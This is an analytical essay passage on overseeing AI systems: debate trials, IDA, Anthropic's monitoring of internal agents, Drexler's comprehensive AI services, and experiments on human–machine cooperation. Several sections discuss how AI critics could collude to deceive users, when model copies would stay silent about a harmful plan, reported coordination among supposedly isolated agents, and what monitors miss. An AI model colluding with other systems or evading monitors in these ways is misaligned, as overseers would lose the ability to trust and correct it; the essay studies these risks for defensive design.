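In 2019 the researcher William Saunders discussed a hypothetical manual that would advise the people in HCH on how to break up questions safely. Clifton suggested that it could also cover conflict, for example with instructions on bargaining in a crisis and on using surrogate goals, which give threateners something harmless to target.

Such a manual would help where people fail because they don't see what is in their interest. The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment chose almost perfectly once they knew their opponents' numbers, so a page explaining the other side's likely response could improve an overseer's decisions.

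Advice may fail if following it is not in the reader's interest. Suppose the manual tells overseers to refuse all threats. A threatener demands 30 points and would lose 10 by carrying out his threat, which would cost the overseer's side 100. If overseers refuse with probability *r* and he always carries out a refused threat, he can expect

30(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 30 − 40*r*

The threatener gains nothing from making threats if *r* is at least 0.75, so the manual works if he believes that overseers follow it at least three quarters of the time. But an overseer who has already received a threat loses 30 points if she pays and 100 if she refuses, so she has an incentive to make an exception. Unless something commits her to following the manual, it is cheap talk, and a threatener who knows her incentives will ignore it.

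Advice to treat a bot like a human also made no difference in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment. The wording of instructions may matter too. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, an explicit ban on misreporting restrained LLMs better than a general reminder about honesty. A manual that also guides models should therefore name the actions it forbids.

IDA could make the advice more binding than a manual would be for people. If overseers consistently refuse threats during training, when nothing is at stake, the model may learn to refuse them and keep refusing when a threat is real. Deciding in advance had a similar advantage in some of the experiments on delegates. This would still work only if the threatener knew how the model behaves and the model's owner could not overrule it.

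Breaking up questions can also hide their purpose. "How long could the port stay closed?" may be part of a shipping forecast or of a plan to threaten a neighbour, and a person or copy who receives only this sub-question can't tell which part of the manual applies. Overseers would have to pass on the purpose of each question, which makes the pieces larger and removes some of the benefit of dividing the work.

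### Debate before a human judge

The copies in IDA have no stake in the overall answer, unlike the models in debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers, and a judge decides who is right. The judge doesn't have to examine everything, because each side has a reason to expose the other's weakest claim. If a question splits into three sub-questions at each of ten levels, there are 59,049 questions at the bottom level. If the debaters always argue about the sub-question they disagree on, the judge has to examine only one of those.

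The idea depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best response to a capable opponent. Honesty may not be the best response if judges have biases that a skilled liar can exploit.

Early results varied with whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. According to Carro and colleagues' review, Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger LLMs helped weaker judges when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't read. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further. In another 2024 study, where debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

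Two human trials tested judges who began with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, while advice from a single AI lowered it by 1.3 per cent. With debate, people reached 70.1 per cent accuracy, and LLM judges playing people with similar backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent.

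Carro and colleagues' 2026 trial had 507 participants and covered ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, including the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. In the comparison group, participants questioned a single adviser assigned to defend either the true or the false statement.

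| How participants judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Alone, on a related question after a debate | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Alone, after questioning one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| In groups by majority vote, after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| In groups by vote weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first row and the last two are statistically significant. The first-row improvement is less impressive because those participants started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people being right after the debate. If all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9 per cent of the time. The trial is therefore better evidence that debate moves people away from mistaken first answers than that it leads them to reliable ones.

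Voting helped more than discussion. In a separate group, accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent after the debate and was 62 per cent after participants discussed it. The researchers calculated the votes afterwards from individual answers, so a designer could get the benefit of voting without bringing judges together.

More confident judges were also more accurate. Among people who judged a debate alone or before a discussion, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent overall. A developer who trained a model only on these confident judgements would have more accurate data but would discard almost three quarters of the judgements collected.

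Neither trial shows that debate beats simply asking a good model. The single adviser in Carro and colleagues' trial defended the false statement as often as the true one, so a participant who followed it blindly would have been right half the time. With an adviser that always gave its best answer and was right 90 per cent of the time, she would have been right equally often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with human judges, which found no overall advantage for the kinds of help tested over consulting an LLM in the ordinary way. The researchers also knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten this baseline with human judges and a modern frontier model.

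Defenders of debate can reply that the baseline assumes the adviser is honest, which an overseer of a more capable system can't take for granted. An adviser assigned to a random side is a crude substitute for one with its own aims. A fairer test would use an adviser that is usually right but misleads people on a few important questions, and count how often each method exposes the misleading advice.

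Replacing the human judge with a weaker model would save money, but Carro and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably work. When given no instructed beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall was not quite significant. The difference in skill between judge and debater matters too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given difference in skill, but every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger. IDA is meant to keep this difference small by improving the model a little in each cycle.

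### Supervising thousands of agents

People already supervise copies of AI models on a large scale, although nobody in these cases is training a model to imitate the whole team. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company oversees the agents that do its research and engineering. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 of these agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor screened every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The system also flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those went to a person.

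These are the company's own figures, but they show how little of the checking people can do themselves. At five minutes each, reviewing a week's flagged transcripts would take more than 8,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 200 people. The 50 that people see would take about four hours. Human review has also become the bottleneck for code inside the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

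Anthropic also found that its staff intervened less often over time, from 5.4 times per session with its coding agent in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have learned when they could safely leave it alone, or they may have stopped making checks that rarely found a problem. Either would lower the number of interventions. Planting errors could help show which happened, because a careful overseer would still find them. Having people review a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag would also help show what the monitor misses.

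## Comprehensive AI services: many people and many systems

The agents on Anthropic's internal platform all work for one company, but in comprehensive AI services (CAIS), many people and organisations with different aims direct their own services. Drexler mainly argues that people could keep such services under control. If he is right, much depends on how those people treat each other and whether they cooperate in groups that include machines.

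### Services instead of an agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI systems by what they do for people. A service performs a bounded task, with a limited purpose, budget and duration. In Drexler's standard example, translation, a superb system might need to know a lot about history, psychology and chemistry, but its task ends when the text is finished. Training it for quality and efficiency gives it no reason to acquire more computers or influence next year's events.

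The services are comprehensive because they include developing new services. Some systems propose designs, while others train, test or monitor the results. AI can therefore improve quickly without any single system rewriting itself. Developers still build agents in this picture, but as products for particular tasks, such as driving a car.

Drexler applies this to the familiar worry that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replies that nobody would naturally assign cancer research to one system as a single task. It consists of many jobs, and law and regulation already require people to oversee the dangerous ones. AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his 2025 restatement of part of the argument, divides large projects into four roles. The right-hand column applies them to a cancer programme.

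| Role | Who fills it | In a cancer programme |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing plans | AI models that compete to offer plans and criticisms | Several models suggest trials and attack each other's suggestions |
| Choosing a plan | People, with competing AI advisers | A research council picks a trial |
| Carrying it out | Specialised agents with budgets and deadlines | Separate systems run the laboratory work and analyse the data |
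| Overseeing it | AI monitors that report to people | Monitors report overspending and breaches of the rules |

### Why the parts need not add up to one agent

The argument that such a system would not behave like a single powerful agent has three premises:

- Any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, including a bounded one. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis.
- Practical tasks are bounded, or people can divide them into tasks that are.
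- A system whose parts have goals need not have a goal of its own.

A vote illustrates the last premise. Suppose three services advise a city on where to build a railway. The first ranks the coast first, then the valley, then the hills. The second ranks the valley first, then the hills, then the coast. The third ranks the hills first, then the coast, then the valley. By two votes to one, the coast beats the valley, the valley beats the hills and the hills beat the coast. Each service has consistent preferences, but no ranking of the routes fits the majority's choices, so the three together don't behave like one agent with a goal.

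Drexler accepts that the whole system may still drift in a direction nobody chose. Services that survive, attract resources and improve will tend to spread, much as firms do in an economy. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and argues that, like an economy's tendencies, they don't amount to a will. This answers the fear of a single scheming machine but is less reassuring about the results, since an economy can overfish a sea without having a will.

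The premise about bounded tasks is the easiest to doubt, because some customers will want a system that makes as much money as it can. Drexler warns of enormous risks if autonomous corporations apply broad knowledge of the world to seeking unlimited profit. He shows that people could get the benefits of advanced AI from bounded services, but not that everyone would be content with them.

### Why the services need not collude

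People could have untrusted AI systems check one another, unless the systems colluded to deceive the people using them. Drexler lists conditions that make such collusion easier or harder, and argues that good engineering already favours the ones that make it harder. The table follows the 2025 version of his list, which adds communication to the five conditions of 2019.

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Why developers might choose the harder case |
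|---|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many | Competing proposals improve the answers |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Any critic can expose a bad answer |
| The systems are alike | They have different histories and opposed aims | Diverse critics find more errors |
| They can communicate freely | Messages pass only through limited channels | Fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
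| They meet repeatedly and see each other's choices | Each choice stands alone and is mostly hidden | Fixed models without memory give stable results |
| They all know their situation | They know only what their task requires | Each system gets information relevant to its task |

We can calculate the effect of the first two conditions. Suppose several services review a plan that would harm the user but benefit all of them. If they all stay silent, each gets 10 points. If any service reports the plan, it fails, and only those that reported it get a reward. With a reward of 2 points, a service does better by staying silent only if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that all the others will too. The table shows how likely each of the others must be to stay silent, assuming they decide independently.

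| Number of services | Reward of 2 points | Reward of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 84% | 94% |
| 100 | 98.4% | 99.5% |

Adding services therefore makes collusion fragile, but mutual silence is still an equilibrium in every case. A service that is certain the others will stay silent gains by staying silent too, as long as the reward is below 10 points. Very capable systems might predict one another well enough to reach that certainty without exchanging a message. A reward above 10 points would remove this equilibrium, but the designer would have to know what the services stood to gain, and the services would have to believe that she would give them the reward.

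Drexler considers a version of this objection in which superintelligent systems deduce each other's existence and reason their way to cooperation. He replies that such systems would also deduce that some of the others were unlike them, including judges and competitors with opposed aims, and would see that collusion was risky. He agrees with Christiano that the case for inevitable collusion rests on unstated assumptions, which is a fair criticism of anyone who dismisses his proposal outright. But even if that case is weak, a particular set of systems might still collude, and Drexler's reply works only if developers have made the systems different.

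### Many services from one model

LLMs have made that harder to assume. Developers now commonly adapt one general model to many tasks through further training and instructions, so a proposer and its critic may be the same model with different prompts. In the example, the 84 per cent threshold does not apply to ten copies that always choose alike. Each copy can infer the other nine choices from its own, and joint silence yields 10 points while joint reporting yields 2.

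Drexler (2025) argues in a June essay in *AI Prospects* that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role in the emerging AI ecosystem. A general model can fill a narrow role, but systems built on one model may make the same errors whatever their roles, as with the copies in IDA. A developer could measure this by counting how often all the critics miss the same planted fault.

Limits on communication also need testing, because METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated with one another.

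### Would people hand over the decisions?

Critics of CAIS also expect competition to push people towards autonomous agents, because waiting for a person's approval takes time. Drexler concedes this for tactical decisions, such as launching a defensive missile or trading shares within a fraction of a second. He argues that strategic decisions have higher stakes and that speed matters less for them. A system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options for people to choose from. A strategy developed slowly can still allow for quick action. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy includes immediate retaliation.

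Whether this holds depends on who bears the losses from a mistake. Suppose two rival firms each decide whether to require human approval for large contracts. The first number in each cell is the first firm's payoff.

| | Second firm keeps approval | Second firm drops it |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps approval | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| First firm drops it | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms drop approval. Drexler in effect claims that strategic decisions have different payoffs, because a firm that gives up control suffers from its own bad decisions. If being the only firm to drop approval earned 5 points instead of 8, both firms could keep approval in equilibrium. But if most of the harm falls on customers or the public, the dilemma returns.

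People can also keep the authority to decide but barely use it. Drexler suggests that a decision maker short of time could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make a quick gut choice. She would keep her veto, but the system that wrote the menu would have made most of the decision. The same would be true of an overseer who decides that checking is not worth the effort.

### The conflict that remains

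Suppose every service is bounded, honest and obedient. Two fishing companies could each ask a service for the most profitable catch this year, act on its correct answer and together ruin the fishery, even though neither service did anything its user would object to.

Drexler lists bad actors, disruptive uses and addictive products among the risks of CAIS. AI Prospects adds that guaranteeing that an AI system behaves well would not be enough, because the people using it might be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) raises a related worry that Drexler's report does not specifically discuss. Services may be better at measurable aims, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving a website's users something of real value. They would then strengthen whoever has measurable aims, even if everyone had access to the same services.

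Drexler pays more attention to relations between people in his recent essays. In one, he argues that the uncertainties of an AI arms race favour security through cooperation. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, likewise treats the view of AI as services as a reason to think about institutions for directing intelligence (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 441*).

The conditions that discourage AI systems from colluding also discourage people from cooperating. The fishing companies are more likely to show restraint if there are few of them, they meet every year and they can see each other's catch. A designer who wants to prevent collusion among critics and encourage cooperation among users has to keep the critics apart while bringing the users together. If users act through the same isolated, memoryless services, they may lose the ability to reward those who cooperate and punish those who don't.

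### Rewards and punishments in mixed groups

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, tested both incentives in a public goods game with nearly 2,000 people. Groups of four played 20 rounds, and each token a player contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, including the contributor.

All the players were people, but in some groups the researchers told each player that the other three members were machines. This deception kept actual machine behaviour from influencing the results. In the basic version, players learned only the group's total. In a second version they also saw each member's contribution, and in the remaining three versions they could then pay to reward members, punish them, or do either.

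| What players could do | Participants | Machine penalty in tokens per round (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| See only the total | 684 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each contribution | 328 | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward | 328 | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish | 324 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also reward or punish | 324 | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but by about the same amount in both kinds of group, so the gap remained. When players had both, the researchers no longer found credible evidence of a machine penalty. The interval for that condition still allows for a penalty of up to 2.3 tokens, so "no detectable penalty" is a safer description than "no penalty".

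The gap closed partly because having both tools, rather than only one, raised contributions with supposed machines by 1.8 tokens. Contributions with people also fell by about 1 token, which narrowed the gap further, though this fall could be chance. Someone who wants to maximise cooperation between people therefore has no reason from this experiment to add punishments to rewards.

The result seems to come from a change in how players responded to being rewarded. How often they used the tools doesn't explain it. Players with both options rewarded people 46 per cent of the time and supposed machines 31 per cent, and they punished either only 3 or 4 per cent of the time. When only rewards were available, players who received two or three from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as though testing whether they could get the same rewards for less. Those who received them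 from people kept their contributions steady. When punishment was also possible, players stopped testing the machines in this way.

If this explanation is right, punishment can work as a credible threat even when no one uses it. But Makovi and colleagues noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, and they call their analysis exploratory. Players also pay for every reward and punishment, so a group could contribute more and still earn less.

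For CAIS, the experiment suggests that letting services reward and punish the people they deal with could make those people more cooperative. It did not test whether people would accept this from a real machine. A company whose booking agent could fine customers would also be tempted to misuse that power.

### One machine among several people

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that found no machine penalty. Groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds of a public goods game, in which each player could contribute up to 100 tokens per round. The researchers told some groups that the bot was a person and others that it was an AI, and programmed it to contribute everything, nothing or the group's previous average. Players saw only the group's total contribution.

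The 236 participants in the final sample contributed about as much with a supposed AI as with a supposed person, although the researchers had predicted a difference. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, put any effect of the label below 5 tokens, a limit the researchers chose but did not register in advance. The amounts that a participant and her group had contributed in the previous round did predict her contribution.

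Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label didn't matter because nobody could tell who had contributed what. But Makovi and colleagues found a clear penalty even when players saw only totals, so that can't be the whole explanation. The number of machines may matter more. In the basic version of Makovi and colleagues' experiment, groups told that one or two of the other players were machines cooperated as much as groups told that everyone was human. The penalty appeared when players were told that all three partners were machines, and so might think their contributions helped no other person. With one AI in a group of four, each person's contributions still benefit two other people.

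The claim that people respond to the group's behaviour also has a weakness, because the link with the previous round's total is a correlation. Members of a generous group may resemble or influence one another in other ways. The bot's strategy provides a better test because the researchers assigned it at random. A bot that contributed everything raised the average contribution by 25 tokens compared with one that contributed nothing, yet people's contributions differed little between the strategies. The experiment was less suited to detecting such small differences. Still, its evidence that one AI label does little harm is stronger than its evidence that one cooperative bot does much good.

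### What people carry over to each other

Machines could also affect how people treat each other afterwards. Mutzner and colleagues had participants play a single prisoner's dilemma with a supposed member of their old group, and found no sign that the earlier label mattered. However, each person made only one yes-or-no choice, so with about 120 people per label, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

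*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes a 2023 experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of participants remotely drove robotic vehicles in a repeated coordination task, with different kinds of automatic braking and steering assistance. The researchers tracked who gave way in each round, and continued after switching the assistance off. They found effects on reciprocity between the drivers that the immediate results of the task would not have shown. A designer who measures only how smoothly traffic flows while the assistance is on could therefore miss a change in how willing drivers are to give way to one another.

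Bots can also help people who want to coordinate but get stuck. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental evidence from Shirado and Nicholas Christakis (2017) that a small fraction of bots behaving randomly can significantly improve human coordination on networks.

A small example shows why random behaviour might help. Four players stand in a line, and each wants a different colour from her neighbours. They have chosen red, blue, blue and red, so the middle two clash. Neither can do better by switching, because she would then clash with the neighbour on her other side. If the first player is a bot that randomly switches to blue, the second player clashes with both neighbours and changes to red. The line becomes blue, red, blue, red, and everyone is satisfied. A bot that kept switching at random would soon spoil this solution,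 so the amount of randomness matters.

### When machines do the group's work

In the collective-risk game that Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied, groups that mixed people and machine delegates reached the target about as often as groups of people alone. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *The art of compensation*, point out that the people in the mixed groups earned more on average, which suggests that they were relying on the machines to contribute.

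Their mathematical model explains why. Suppose six players have 10 points each, and each can contribute one point. If at least three contribute, everyone keeps what she has left. Otherwise they all lose everything with probability *r*. A contribution saves the group only if exactly two others contribute. If the chance of this is *P*, contributing is worthwhile when

10*rP* > 1

*P* must exceed 11 per cent when the risk is 90 per cent, and 50 per cent when the risk is 20 per cent. If three of the players are replaced with machines that always contribute, *P* is zero and the people should contribute nothing. If the machines never contribute, contributions from all three people are needed.

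Suppose the machines contribute 80 per cent of the time, either all together or not at all, as Terrucha and colleagues assume. If the risk is 90 per cent, a person should contribute only if she thinks each of the other two people is more than about 75 per cent likely to contribute. If the risk is 40 per cent, she should never contribute.

The model does not assume that people make this calculation. It is evolutionary, meaning that strategies spread through a population when they earn more. From time to time one player compares her earnings with another's and may copy that player's strategy, with probability

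1 / (1 + exp(−*s* × difference in earnings))

where *s* measures how strongly earnings influence copying. If the other player earns one point more, the chance is 73 per cent when *s* is 1 and over 99 per cent when *s* is 5. Players also occasionally switch at random. The machines never change their strategy.

When the risk is high, people in the model cooperate much less if the machines cooperate, and more if the machines do not, to compensate. When the risk is low, few people would have contributed anyway, so cooperative machines greatly improve the group's chances without reducing human effort.

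It also matters whether machines replace people or join them. Two people who need three contributions can't succeed on their own, so adding machines can only help them. Where people were already managing a high-risk problem, Terrucha and colleagues generally find that machines don't improve success. Helpful machines are therefore least useful where a group has the most to lose, unless the group was too small to succeed without them.

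### What the models leave out

Han and colleagues review other evolutionary models of mixed populations. In some, a small fraction of machines that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation, although this depends on how strongly people copy those who earn more. In others, machines that help only players with a good reputation can bring about large-scale cooperation.

These predictions apply to populations that adapt over a long time, while Mutzner and colleagues' participants played ten rounds. A bot that has little effect over ten rounds could still have a large one over years of imitation. The models may also be wrong about people. Players in Terrucha and colleagues' model respond only to earnings, so they don't care whether a partner is a machine. Makovi and colleagues' participants did care, although the payoffs were the same.

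Han and colleagues acknowledge several omissions. People in different societies see machines differently, machines differ from one another, and laws about transparency change what people expect. Most of the models also treat machines as independent, whereas real ones may coordinate because they belong to one company or serve the same interest group. Han and colleagues propose models with two levels, one for individual agents and one for the organisations behind them.

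### Markets of AI agents

A market in which AI agents buy and sell for their users has both levels. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) is an experimental market of this kind. Such experiments can show what happens when many agents share a tendency, which is hard to learn by studying one principal and one delegate.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them $60 per unit, and each can charge $70 or $100. Some buyers' agents compare prices, while the rest accept whichever seller replies first. If both sellers charge $70, each sells to 50 of the 100 buyers and earns $500. A seller who raises her price to $100 loses all the agents that compare prices but keeps half of those that don't. If the share of agents that accept the first reply is *q*, she earns 50*q* × $40, or $2,000*q*.

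Raising the price is therefore profitable once *q* is above 25 per cent. Each seller's best price is then $100 whatever the other charges, so even users whose agents compare carefully have to pay it. If one developer's model acts for 30 per cent of buyers, an update that makes it accept the first reply could raise the price for everyone.

Nobody colludes in this example, and every agent completes a bounded task for its user. The harm comes from many agents making the same mistake at once. An experimenter could test for this harm by keeping the sellers and the users' wishes fixed while varying how many buyers use the same model. If prices rose with the number of buyers sharing a model, a developer who tested only one agent acting for one user would have missed the problem.
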